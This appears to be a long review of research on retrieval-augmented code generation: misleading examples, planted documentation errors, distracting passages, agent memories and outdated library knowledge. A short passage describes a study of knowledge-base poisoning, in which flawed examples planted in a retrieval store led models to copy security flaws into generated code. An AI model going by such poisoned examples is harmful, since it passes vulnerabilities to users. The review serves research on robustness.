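Chen and colleagues show one of the Ivy failures in detail. It involves ivy.conv1d_transpose, which performs a transposed convolution, an operation that neural networks use to lengthen a sequence. The third argument, strides, sets how far apart the function spreads the input values. The fourth, padding, is either "VALID" or "SAME" and affects the length of the result. With 28 input values, a filter of length 3 and a stride of 2, "VALID" gives 57 values and "SAME" gives 56.

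```python
# The only example in the document
ivy.conv1d_transpose(x, filters, 1, 'VALID', out=x)

# What Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote
ivy.conv1d_transpose(x, filters, strides=2, padding='VALID')

# What the task needed
ivy.conv1d_transpose(x, filters, 2, 'SAME')
```

The model copied only part of the line. It correctly changed the stride from 1 to 2 and left out the final argument, but it kept "VALID". The prompt included the expected output, which was some evidence that "VALID" was wrong, but to use it the model would have had to work out what each setting produces.

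The call contains a second error, which the model did not copy from the example. In Ivy, `strides` is a positional-only parameter, so the caller must give its value by position and can't write `strides=2`. The description specified this and the example followed it, but the model named the argument anyway. This error alone would have stopped the code from running. The model would have avoided it by copying the form of the example more closely.

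Chen and colleagues then added four more examples to the document, two with "VALID" and two with "SAME". With these, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote the correct call, with the right padding and without naming strides. They take this as a sign that varied examples help a model distinguish between uses instead of copying one. But the model may still have copied, this time from a better example. Only the first explanation suggests that varied examples would help with a use that none of them shows.

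Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on one function and didn't repeat it across the 133, so it isn't known how many of the other failures more examples would fix, or how many examples a function needs. Several interacting arguments can be combined in far more ways than a documentation page can show.

### Choosing the wrong function

With five documents in the prompt, the model also has to choose between functions. In the earlier case, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B chose wrongly, using ends_with instead of starts_with. The two Polars functions take the same kind of argument and differ only in which end of a text they check, so their examples look almost identical. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the wrong function caused most of the failures in which the right document was among the five.

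The problem was the other documents in the prompt. The starts_with document already contained the task's solution, so a better example of the function would not necessarily have helped.

Liu and colleagues measured a similar loss on 960 tasks for which the retriever had found at least part of the right function's documentation in every condition they compared. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 6.4 percentage points fewer tasks with the retrieved text than with only the complete documentation of the right function. Documentation for other functions may have caused some of this loss, but some may also have come from missing text, because the retriever sometimes returned only part of the right document.

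### Errors planted in the documentation

Chen and colleagues tested whether the model follows the example or the description when the two disagree. They planted errors in the function's name, either by putting "func_" in front of it, so that ivy.add became ivy.func_add, or by replacing it with a synonym. They made each change in either the text (the description and parameter list) or the example code, and left the other part correct.

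They also had GPT-4o invent an extra parameter or rename the existing ones, but only in the text. The table shows the relative change in the pass rate, averaged over the four libraries, with the top five documents in the prompt:

| Planted error | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "func_" in the text | −3% | −3% | −8% | −3% |
| "func_" in the example | −5% | −37% | −13% | −37% |
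| Synonym in the text | −11% | −14% | −12% | −7% |
| Synonym in the example | −5% | −3% | −8% | −13% |
| Invented parameter in the text | −2% | −6% | −2% | −4% |
| Renamed parameters in the text | −13% | −14% | −10% | −5% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost more than a third of their passes when the example used the wrong name, "func_", even though the text gave the right one. They lost only 3% when "func_" was in the text, so they evidently relied more on the example code than on the text. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was hardly affected in either case.

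But GPT-4o-mini didn't always follow the code. It lost 14% when the synonym was in the text and only 3% when it was in the example. The other three models didn't consistently follow one over the other either. Chen and colleagues suggest that when two names are clearly different, models use the rest of the document to choose between them. A name like func_add may be more misleading because it contains the real name and so doesn't look like a contradiction.

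The models mostly did not use the invented parameter, since the example worked without it. Renamed parameters caused more errors, but only when the model passed arguments by name. Python usually accepts arguments by position, so a call such as `ivy.add(x, y)` works whatever names the documentation gives the parameters.

Familiarity with the library reduced the harm somewhat. On Pandas, a very popular data library, "func_" in the example lowered GPT-4o-mini's performance by only 1%, but lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's by 20%.

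In all these tests, the example was otherwise the task's own solution, so it was reasonable for the models to rely on it. Chen and colleagues also did not change the arguments in the example code, because they didn't think GPT-4o could edit code precisely enough. The table therefore shows how models handle a wrong name in an example, but not how they handle a wrong value such as "VALID".

Li and colleagues found that the variable names in an example affect how often models solve a puzzle, even though the names don't change what the code does. They gave models the puzzle's own solution with its variables renamed. With neutral names such as var0 and var1, GPT-4o-mini's pass rate in Python fell from 78% to 62%. With common names that didn't fit the variables' purpose, it fell to 56%. The stronger Qwen2.5-32B fell from 99% to 93% with neutral names and to 86% with ill-fitting ones. If the models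 had copied the solution or followed its logic, the new names should have made little difference.

### What to put in the documentation

The most useful change is to add examples that differ in the arguments users are likely to vary. For conv1d_transpose, that means showing both padding settings and more than one stride. Five examples that all use "VALID" would probably be little better than one. More varied examples might also help retrieval, because a request is more likely to share code with one of them.

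Examples should not replace the signature and parameter descriptions. In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, deleting the parameter list made almost no difference, and sometimes helped slightly, but the example in those documents already contained the answer. When the example didn't fit, every model did better with the full document than with the example alone. Liu and colleagues recommend pairing runnable examples with explicit signatures and pointing out what has changed in the interface.

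A function's signature alone doesn't guarantee that a model will call it correctly. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B the signature of ndonnx.where(cond, a, b), which returns a where the condition is true and b elsewhere, but the model passed only the condition. An example with all three arguments might have prevented this.

Someone with limited time to check a document should check the example code first, since an error there can reduce some models' passes by a third. Chen and colleagues also suggest writing out parameter names in examples where the function allows it, because it is unclear what a bare 2 controls. Descriptive variable names are worth using for a similar reason.

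Removing examples is harder to recommend. It helped on 133 functions, but these came from a library that resembles better-known ones, and maintainers of a documentation store can't know in advance which requests an example will fit. For an unfamiliar library, Liu and colleagues' results suggest that removing examples would do more harm than good.

### Reasoning models and coding agents

The models in the Ivy test are around two years old. The mismatched example affected the two strongest of the four ordinary models least, so current models may well copy less. However, none of these studies repeated the test on a current model.

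Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. In *AdaptEval* (2026), a benchmark for adapting existing code snippets, reasoning models scored up to 102% higher than the best ordinary models when the prompt didn't state what to change, but they still did much worse than when the prompt spelled out the adaptations. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that when a worked example and a question share much of their wording, reasoning models often treat them as equivalent and copy the example's steps or even its conclusion. Two uses of the same function share nearly all their wording, so reasoning may not fully protect against examples that show a different use.

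Coding agents can open files and search for documentation instead of receiving a fixed set of documents. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* that GPT-5.6 Luna read 15 library files at high reasoning effort, but only 2 at low effort. An agent that reads more has a better chance of finding the function's signature or a second example. But Luna searched for function names it expected to find, so it missed features it didn't know about.

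Orlanski and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra to design libraries for coding agents. Their instructions included supplying runnable examples, planning the library around the programs that would use it, and testing it with other agents. Agents wrote somewhat simpler programs with these libraries, but the researchers tested the instructions only together, so the effect of the examples alone is unknown.

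It is also unclear how often agents see such examples. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) tracked how coding agents use documentation and found that API reference pages accounted for only 1.3% of the interactions. Agents used instruction files written for them far more often, so a misleading example in one of those files could affect more code than the same example on a reference page.

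## Why near matches can mislead more than unrelated text

A retrieved example harms the generated code only if the model uses it and it is wrong for the task. Unrelated text is nearly always wrong for the task, but models mostly ignore it. They are much more likely to use an example that closely resembles the request, and often they should. Such an example misleads them when it does something other than what the task requires, as when the Polars document for ends_with is retrieved for a task that needs starts_with.

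### Reliance times error

A simple formula describes the trade-off:

expected harm = R × W

R is the chance that the model relies on the example, and W is the chance that the example is wrong for the task. As the example becomes more similar to the request, R tends to rise and W tends to fall. The formula is an explanation, not a law that anyone has measured, and the numbers in this table are invented:

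| Retrieved example | R | W | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated code | 5% | 95% | about 5% |
| Code for a related task | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Code for nearly the same task | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The code for a related task does the most harm, even though it is right far more often than the unrelated code.

Harm peaks at intermediate similarity only if the closest examples are mostly right. Suppose similarity, s, runs from 0 to 1, and R = s. If W = 1 − s, the harm is s(1 − s), which is highest at s = 0.5. But if even the most similar examples are wrong half the time, with W = 1 − s/2, the harm is s(1 − s/2), which rises until s = 1.

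Multiplying R by W also assumes that, among equally similar examples, the model relies on the wrong ones as often as the right ones. A model that can spot bad examples would rely on them less often, but spotting them probably gets harder as similarity rises. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) tested whether models could tell if two programs do the same thing. When the programs did different things, models answered wrongly more often if the programs were more similar, although such errors were uncommon overall.

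### When the closest match is outdated

Outdated examples are an exception to the rule that W falls as similarity rises. The version 1.8 page for torch.lstsq, retrieved for a project that uses PyTorch 2.6, looks almost exactly right, so R might be 90%. But the function no longer works, so W is 100%. The expected harm would then be 90%, three times as high as for the related task in the table.

The signature experiment by Weng and colleagues came close to this extreme when the prompt contained only the old definition.

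### When an example helps on balance

Examples also do good, which R × W leaves out. Let *a* be the chance that the model would solve the task without the example. Suppose that relying on a right example always produces working code and relying on a wrong one never does. The pass rate with the example is then

(1 − R) × a + R × (1 − W)

and subtracting *a* gives the change that the example makes:

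change in pass rate = R × (1 − W − a)

So an example helps on average when it is more likely to be right than the model is to succeed alone. For the related task in the table, where R is 60% and W is 50%, a model that would solve 20% of such tasks alone gains 18 percentage points from the example, while a model that would solve 80% loses 18.

This may be why imperfect examples helped so much with the unfamiliar functions in NovelAPIBench but hurt performance on Ivy, where the models could already solve most tasks from the description and parameter list.

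*Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (2026) reports a similar split on 599 algorithm problems. Adding retrieved code snippets hardly changed the average pass rate of 13 models, which went from 41.2% to 40.9%. On the 219 hardest problems, which the models had solved less than 25% of the time, the rate rose from 12.9% to 16.9%, so it must have fallen by roughly three points on the other 380. Some of the gain on the hard problems may be luck, because the researchers selected problems on which the models had just done badly, and the models would have done better on a few of them on a second try anyway.

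### Do models rely more on closer examples?

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that store their past tasks and outputs, then retrieve the most similar ones as examples for new tasks. One agent, EHRAgent, writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. Another plans routes for self-driving cars, and the third detects network attacks. In all three, the more a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output.

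That correlation doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks should have similar solutions. Comparing results when the agents stored different things gives better evidence. EHRAgent answered 16.9% of about 2,400 questions correctly when it kept only its initial 100 records. Accuracy fell to 13.0% when it also stored everything it produced, right or wrong, and rose to 38.9% when it added only outputs that led to the correct answer. As the driving agent's memory grew, the records it retrieved became more similar to its current tasks, but its success rate was high only when the memory was accurate. In the formula's terms, similarity raised R either way, and the quality of the store determined W.

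*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that, when generating code, models copy an example more closely, including its flaws, if it is more similar to the request.

Similar form may matter as much as similar subject. Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Solution or Skeleton?*, placed a short function above the one a model had to complete. The two functions did different things, but the first had a placeholder such as "pass" or "raise NotImplementedError" instead of code. The median model, of the 23 open models tested, copied that placeholder into the new function on 93% to 98% of tasks, depending on the placeholder. An embedding of what the two functions do would not have placed them close together. The effect disappeared when models answered freely in a chat, so it mainly concerns editors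 that ask a model to continue a file.

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Question-answering experiments have measured reliance on useless text more directly than code experiments have. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave a language model a question and one passage that didn't contain the answer. They told it to answer from the passage, or to output NO-RESPONSE if the answer wasn't there. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is

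DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to NO-RESPONSE. A score near 0 means that the model almost certainly declines to answer, as it should. A score near 1 means that it almost certainly gives an answer anyway.

Every passage in this test is wrong for the question, so W is 100% and the score roughly measures R. The measure is inexact because a model can also score high by ignoring the passage and answering from what it learned in training. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, reasoning that this effect would be about equal for all of them.

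The study used 4,700 questions from four public collections (Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions) and retrieved passages from Wikipedia. To make sure the passages were irrelevant, it excluded any that contained or implied the known answer.

They then tested whether distracting passages still do harm when the right passage is also in the prompt. For this they used Natural Questions and called a passage weak if its score was below 0.2 and hard if it was above 0.8. They tried each pair of passages in both orders and averaged the results:

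| Model | Right passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor | Points lost to the hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 |
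| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 |

One hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points, while a weak one lowered it by at most 5.4. The largest model lost the least, but the hard distractor still lowered its accuracy six times as much as the weak one did. The same passages tended to distract different models. Irrelevant passages that the retriever ranked higher were more distracting on average, and those in the top few were even more distracting after reranking.

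A weak distractor isn't the same as unrelated text. For that comparison, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added either a random document or a misleading passage, which a language model had written for that particular question. These are the scores on three question-answering tests:

| Model and test | Nothing added | Random document | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MultihopRAG | 84.0% | 81.0% | 33.0% |
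| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MuSiQue | 87.3% | 85.0% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SealQA | 65.6% | 65.1% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MultihopRAG | 70.0% | 41.0% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MuSiQue | 80.0% | 69.0% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, SealQA | 60.4% | 51.2% | 41.4% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the misleading passage was far more harmful than the random document on two tests and made little difference on the third. DeepSeek-R1's results were more mixed, and on MultihopRAG the random document did much more harm than the misleading one. A random document offers no plausible answer to copy, so it must do harm in some other way, which R × W doesn't cover. Earlier work by Cuconasu and colleagues, which Amiraz and colleagues cite, found that random passages did not lower answer quality.

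### A competing answer matters more than a shared topic

Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write distracting passages of four kinds:

- **Related topic:** a passage on a closely related subject without an answer. For a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, it might give his son's.
- **Hypothetical:** a passage about a different situation, such as ancient Rome, in which the answer would be different.
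- **Negation:** a passage that mentions a wrong answer and denies it.
- **Modal statement:** a passage that offers a wrong answer as something that may be true.

Despite its shared topic, the first kind was the least distracting of the four on average, and modal statements were the most distracting. This is evidence against the idea that a shared topic is enough to distract a model, and against any account in which R simply rises with similarity of subject.

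Another of their methods points the same way. They altered the retriever to look for passages that were close to the question but far from its answer, by subtracting the answer's embedding from the question's:

E(q, a) = E(q) − λE(a)

Here a is the known answer, and λ sets how strongly to avoid it. The aim was to find passages on the right subject that would mislead a model without containing the answer, but the passages found were among the least distracting. Moving away from the right answer probably also moves away from wrong answers of the same type, such as other dates or film titles, which a model might have picked up by mistake. The subtraction may also have made the passages less relevant to the question in general.

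In one of their examples, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. Falcon-3-3B answered correctly when the added passage named films that featured different songs by Willie Nelson. It answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* when the added passage described a popular misconception that the song first appeared in that film, even though the passage stated outright that this was incorrect. Both of these added passages were about Nelson's songs in films, but only the second linked a wrong film to the song in the question. Llama-3.3-70B was much less distracted by the second passage, with a distraction score of 0.04 against 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B.

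Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in reasoning tasks. They surrounded each problem with others that resembled it to varying degrees. Close resemblance lowered accuracy on maths problems, where the surrounding problems shared the topic but used a different operation. It lowered accuracy even more on analogies, where the surrounding problems suggested a different rule. It did not lower accuracy when the task was to follow a chain of facts, because the names in the question were enough to identify the right chain.

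For code, this suggests that an example misleads when it contains something the model could use in place of the correct code. A page that explains least squares without any code is on the right subject but has no call to copy. An example containing torch.linalg.solve(A, B) is more likely to mislead because the call takes the same arguments in the same order as the correct call, but fails if A isn't square. The "VALID" copied in the Ivy example was a smaller competing answer. This is an analogy from question answering, not a result about code. If it holds, R depends less on the similarity score than on whether the example contains an alternative the model could copy, which retrievers don't measure.

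### Similar code next to correct information

The clearest evidence that similar code can do harm comes from Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*. They asked models to write whole functions for existing software projects and varied what else was in the prompt:

- file context, meaning everything before the missing function in the same file
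- called functions, meaning the project's own functions that the correct solution calls
- similar code, meaning the five snippets from the project that were closest to the correct solution

When the retriever searched for similar code, it had access to the correct solution, which no real system would have. The code it found should therefore have been a better match than a retriever could normally find.

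Gu and colleagues used two benchmarks, CoderEval and RepoExec, and tried every combination. The table shows GPT-4o mini's Pass@1, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt:

| Added to the request | CoderEval | RepoExec |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.26% | 16.62% |
| Similar code | 20.00% | 16.90% |
| Called functions | 25.65% | 25.63% |
| Called functions and similar code | 22.17% | 25.36% |
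| File context | 30.43% | 29.01% |
| File context and similar code | 14.35% | 22.53% |
| File context and called functions | 36.52% | 37.75% |
| All three | 19.57% | 29.86% |

The best prompts contained the file context and the called functions. Adding similar code to them cut the model's CoderEval score from 36.52% to 19.57%, barely above its score with nothing added. When the prompt included only file context and similar code, the model scored lower on CoderEval than with nothing added.

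On its own, similar code helped a little on both benchmarks, although the gains are small enough to be chance. It did more harm as the rest of the prompt became more useful. On CoderEval, adding similar code changed the pass rate by about +2 points with no other context, −3 with the called functions, −16 with the file context and −17 with both. This roughly matches the formula R × (1 − W − a), since a rises from 18% to 37% across these cases while the snippets stay the same.

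The results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were milder. Adding similar code to the best prompt lowered its rate from 25.22% to 22.17% on CoderEval and from 38.59% to 32.67% on RepoExec. Similar code on its own lowered the CoderEval rate from 17.39% to 13.48% and left the RepoExec rate almost unchanged.

Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to snippets that do something different from the target function. According to *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026), type errors in code written with retrieval suggest the same kind of mismatch, between a retrieved template and the task. But Gu and colleagues didn't test unrelated code of the same length, so their experiment doesn't show that similar code is worse. Five snippets also make the prompt longer, which may itself do harm. Gu and colleagues found much longer prompts in tasks that GPT-4o mini or Gemini solved when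 given the called functions but failed when the file context was added.

### Completing a line and writing a whole function

Many earlier systems retrieve similar code because doing so works well for code completion, where only a few lines are missing. Gu and colleagues argue that a project is likely to contain a similar line but much less likely to contain a function that does the same job as the one being written.

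Suppose a project contains the first function below and a programmer needs the second, which should return only unpaid orders:

```python
# Retrieved from the project
def load_users(path):
    rows = read_csv(path)
    log.info("loaded %d rows", len(rows))
    return [r for r in rows if r["active"]]

# To be written: return the unpaid orders
def load_orders(path):
    ...
```

If only the logging line is missing from load_orders, load_users supplies it exactly. The code around the gap also limits what the line can be, so a bad suggestion would be fairly easy to notice. If the whole body is missing, the first two lines of load_users are still right, but the last line selects active users, and an order may not even have an "active" field. The model has to keep part of the example and replace the rest, with no surrounding code to show which part to keep. At the same similarity score, W can therefore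 be much higher when the task is to write a function than when it is to finish a line.

It follows that good results on code completion are weak evidence that similar code will help with larger tasks.

### Retrieving functions to call instead of code to imitate

Since the called functions had helped so much, Gu and colleagues built a system to find them without knowing the solution. They call it AllianceCoder, and it works in three stages:

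1. Before any request arrives, a language model writes a plain-English description of every function in the project. An embedding model turns each description into a vector.
2. When a request arrives, the language model breaks it into steps and describes the functions that each step might need. It then extends this list, in case one description covers work that takes several functions.
3. For each description, the retriever finds the project function whose own description is closest. The functions it finds go into the prompt along with the file context and the request.

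AllianceCoder still relies on similarity, but it compares the purpose of a function with the purpose of a step. It doesn't look for code that resembles the finished answer. These are GPT-4o mini's first-attempt pass rates:

| Method | CoderEval | RepoExec |
|---|---|---|
| RepoCoder, which retrieves similar code | 14.35% | 19.72% |
| RLCoder, which learns what code to retrieve | 16.52% | 31.55% |
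| File context only | 30.43% | 29.01% |
| AllianceCoder | 36.52% | 34.93% |
| File context and the correct called functions | 36.52% | 37.75% |

On CoderEval, AllianceCoder did as well as a prompt containing exactly the right functions. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the gain over file context alone was smaller on CoderEval, from 23.04% to 24.78%, but the correct functions would have raised the score only to 25.22%.

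When Gu and colleagues matched the step descriptions against the functions' code instead of their written descriptions, GPT-4o mini's CoderEval rate fell from 36.52% to 23.47%.

AllianceCoder did well even though its retrieval was far from accurate. Even counting functions already in the file, it supplied fewer than half of the functions that the correct solutions called. With GPT-4o mini, it also retrieved more functions than the solution needed in nearly three quarters of tasks. These extra functions evidently did less harm than the five similar snippets had. One possible reason is that an extra function doesn't offer a competing version of the whole answer, though it can still be a competing choice for a single call, as ends_with was.

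### Misleading memories in coding agents

An agent's memory is a kind of retrieval store whose examples come from the agent's own past work. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected memories from six coding benchmarks and tested a coding agent on each benchmark with memories from the other five, so the memories came from other kinds of programming task. For each task, the agent received the three memories with the highest similarity scores.

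The most helpful memories were short general lessons, such as advice to check a fix with a quick test. On average, they raised the share of tasks GPT-5 mini solved, with three attempts per task, from 52.3% to 56.0%. Raw records of past commands and their results raised it only to 53.4%, and lowered it on two of the six benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues then examined tasks that the agent had solved without memories but failed with them. One of the three causes they identified was a memory that resembled the task on the surface but had a different underlying structure. The agent used the memory as a starting point and carried over assumptions that didn't apply. In one case, it applied an R file-writing routine to a C++ task.

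In another case, the memory was a partial match and contained an outdated call. It recorded an earlier attempt to predict house prices, in which the agent had called scikit-learn's OneHotEncoder with sparse=False. The installed version rejected this argument, and the record included the error message. On the new task, the agent used the record to guide its first steps, followed it too literally and failed with an error. It succeeded when it instead received a general lesson that included advice to adapt to changes in the library.

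These cases show how a similar memory can mislead an agent, but not how often. Kim and colleagues also did not measure whether more similar memories did more harm. However, general lessons worked better than raw records, which fits the idea of a competing answer, because a lesson about testing contains no command that an agent could copy into the wrong place.

### Has anyone measured a peak in the middle?

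No study of code appears to have directly measured whether near matches mislead more than unrelated text. That would require sorting retrieved examples by similarity and checking whether those in the middle do more harm than those at either end. Three studies come close, but none settles the question.

Only Lin and colleagues grouped code retrievals by similarity. The share of generated programs with security flaws rose steadily with similarity, with no peak in the middle. But their store contained flawed examples chosen to match likely requests, so retrieved examples in the more similar groups were also more often flawed. In that store, W rose with similarity instead of falling, so no peak should be expected.

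Lee and colleagues sorted their distractors into five groups by similarity to the question. With each step up in similarity, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. Again, harm did not peak before the most similar group, but every distractor was useless by design, so harm depended only on how much the models relied on them. This is good evidence that reliance rises with similarity, at least outside code, but the study did not test what happens when closer examples are more often right.

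The nearest thing to a peak comes from Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They asked models to find one record among 300 and varied the other 299, keeping the total length the same:

| Other records | Similarity of names | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 0.004 | 100% | 100% |
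| Same subject, different attribute | 0.005 | 100% | 100% |
| Same format, different name | 0.010 | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Same surname | 0.317 | 100% | 98.3% |

Accuracy was lowest with records that shared a format and recovered with records that had similar names. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the first names may have been enough to distinguish records with a shared surname. They warn against treating the four rows as points on one scale, since each changes a different kind of similarity. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was statistically significant, and the task was to look up a fact, not to write code.

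To test this directly for code, researchers would give a model tasks it can sometimes solve alone, along with examples ranging from unrelated to closely matching. For each example, they would record whether it fitted the task, whether the model copied from it and whether the resulting code worked. They would also need to run every task with no example and with unrelated code of the same length, to separate the effect of a misleading example from that of a longer prompt.

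## When a model follows retrieved text and when it follows its training

Models can also ignore current documentation and follow outdated training. For example, when the retriever returns the current page for torch.linalg.lstsq, the model may still write torch.lstsq because it learned the older function in training. The code then fails just as it would have without retrieval.

When text in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, researchers call it a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes two related kinds. In an inter-context conflict, two texts in the prompt contradict each other, as when Weng and colleagues supplied both the old and the current definition of a function. In an intra-memory conflict, what the model learned in training is inconsistent, so it gives different answers to the same question worded differently. Intra-memory conflicts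 are likely with code because training data mixes many versions of the same library.

### Four combinations of prompt and training

Suppose a task needs the current call. The likely result depends on whether the retrieved text and the trained-in knowledge are up to date:

| Retrieved text | Trained-in knowledge | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | Current call |
| Current | Outdated | Current call if the model follows the prompt, old call if it follows its training |
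| Outdated | Current | Old call if the model follows the prompt, current call if it follows its training |
| Outdated | Outdated | Old call |

If both are outdated, there is no conflict to alert the model, and the error will probably go unnoticed until someone runs the code.

Often the model knows too little about a function for its training to conflict with the retrieved text. This was mostly true in Weng and colleagues' experiment on function signatures, where the models rarely wrote either the old or the current version without retrieval. Their heavy reliance on retrieved old definitions is therefore weak evidence about what a model does when it has learned the current one.

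Neither source is always the right one to follow. Suppose the two disagree and exactly one is current. Let p be the chance that the retrieved text is the current one, and f the chance that the model follows it. The chance that the model chooses the current call is then

f × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p)

When retrieved text conflicts with a model's training, following the prompt more often makes the model choose correctly more often if the retrieved text is the current source in more than half of the conflicts, and less often if it is current in less than half. For example, a model that follows the prompt 95% of the time chooses correctly in 86% of conflicts if the retrieved text is current in 90% of them, but in only 32% if it is current in 30%.

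### Current documentation against outdated training

*When LLMs Lag Behind* is the most direct test of current documentation against outdated training. Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes from the release notes of eight Python libraries: NumPy, Pandas, SciPy, scikit-learn, Matplotlib, Keras, JAX and PyTorch. SciPy accounted for 118 of the changes, and all 270 came from versions released after December 2023. The team chose 11 models whose knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends, was before that month.

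The prompt named a changed function and asked for a short program showing how to use it. In one condition, the model received only a brief description of the change, for example that SciPy had removed scipy.histogram and programmers should use numpy.histogram instead. In the other, it also received the function's documentation, including its signature, parameters and usage notes.

Ashik and colleagues used two measures:

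adoption rate = A / N

executable rate = E / A

N is the number of programs the model wrote. A is the number that used the update at all, even incorrectly. E is the number of those that ran without an error on the target version. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether each program adopted the update, and it agreed with human judges on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000 programs. The executable rate doesn't measure whether the output was right, and it leaves out programs that ignored the update, because a program that calls some other function may still run without an error.

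With only the description, an average of 74.64% of programs adopted the update, and an average of 42.55% of those ran. Documentation raised these averages to 92.87% and 66.36%. The share of all programs that both adopted the update and ran was about a third with the description and 58% with documentation.

The results varied by kind of change. These are averages over the 11 models:

| Kind of change | Number of changes | Adoption, description only | Adoption, with documentation | Executable, with documentation |
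|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed function | 45 | 59% | 95% | 77% |
| Modified function | 128 | 77% | 87% | 58% |
| New function | 97 | 88% | 97% | 64% |

Documentation helped models adopt API changes most when they had to replace a deprecated function. CodeLlama-13B used the replacement in 16% of its programs when it had just the description, but in 89% with documentation. Ashik and colleagues suggest that replacements were easier to use correctly because the models had already seen many of them in training.

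Modified functions were the hardest. The name usually stays the same while an argument changes, and Ashik and colleagues think this makes the prompt conflict more directly with what the model learned in training. They didn't test that explanation separately. New functions conflict less because the model learned no older version of them, though it may have learned an older function that does a similar job.

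### Differences between models

With documentation, GPT-4o mini did best, with 98.6% adoption and 76.6% of its programs running. The three open model families had similar adoption rates, between 91% and 94%, but the share of programs that ran varied more, from 75.8% for DeepSeek-Coder to 61.6% for CodeLlama and 60.3% for the DeepSeek-R1 models, which are small reasoning models. The R1 models nearly always used new functions, but only 38% to 47% of the resulting programs ran, compared with at least 70% for every other model.

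Larger models generally adopted changes more often. On modified functions, adoption rose from 72% for the smallest DeepSeek-Coder to 91% for the largest. Executability was 63%, 73% and 68% for the three sizes, so it did not rise steadily.

In a few cases, documentation lowered the executable rate. On modified functions, CodeLlama-13B's rate fell from 42% to 14%, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 78% to 70%. Both models adopted more of the changes with documentation, so the rates with and without it cover slightly different sets of programs, but that can't explain a drop as large as CodeLlama's.

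### Ignored changes, old calls and wrong arguments

Ashik and colleagues analysed the errors that remained under their most helpful prompts, which included the documentation and also told the model to reason first and check its own code. Of 2,970 programs, 195 still made no use of the update. GPT-5 mini sorted these 195 by cause:

- 42.1% left out what the update required
- 16.4% used only the old function
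- 12.3% mixed old and new usage

Most of the others contained invented functions or irrelevant code.

The 16.4% amounts to 32 programs, or about 1% of the total. Going straight back to the old function was therefore rare when the model had full documentation and a prompt that named the new one. But some of the omissions look much the same. Asked to demonstrate numpy.unique_values, a function added in NumPy 2.0, GPT-4o mini used the new name for a variable and called the older function:

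```python
unique_values = np.unique(array)
```

Ashik and colleagues count this as an omission. Modified functions accounted for 173 of the 195 failures, and most often the model called the right function but ignored the change to its parameters. That is close to using the old signature, so knowledge from training probably explains more than the 32 programs.

Another 781 programs used the update but failed to run. Wrong arguments caused 26.6% of these failures, and wrong assumptions about what the function does caused 16%. In one program, GPT-4o mini called SciPy's new cubature function with rule='genz-malek', a misspelling of 'genz-malik' rather than a name remembered from an older version.

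Of the 781 failures, 47.9% were unrelated to the update, and many of those were syntax errors. Outdated knowledge therefore doesn't account for all of the failures behind the 66% executable rate. *Learning from Execution* (2026) supports this with tests on libraries absent from public training data, where models could not have learned an old version. Even the right documentation mainly helped the models choose a function, not use it correctly.

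### What models know about older and newer versions

How often retrieved text conflicts with a model's training depends on what the model has learned about each library version. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) measured this knowledge in *LibEvoBench* by testing 13 models on 29 library versions: ten of PyTorch, ten of NumPy and nine of SciPy. They chose the versions that public GitHub projects used most.

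There were three tasks, with about 124,000 test items in all:

- **Calling:** fill in a missing library call in code from a real project.
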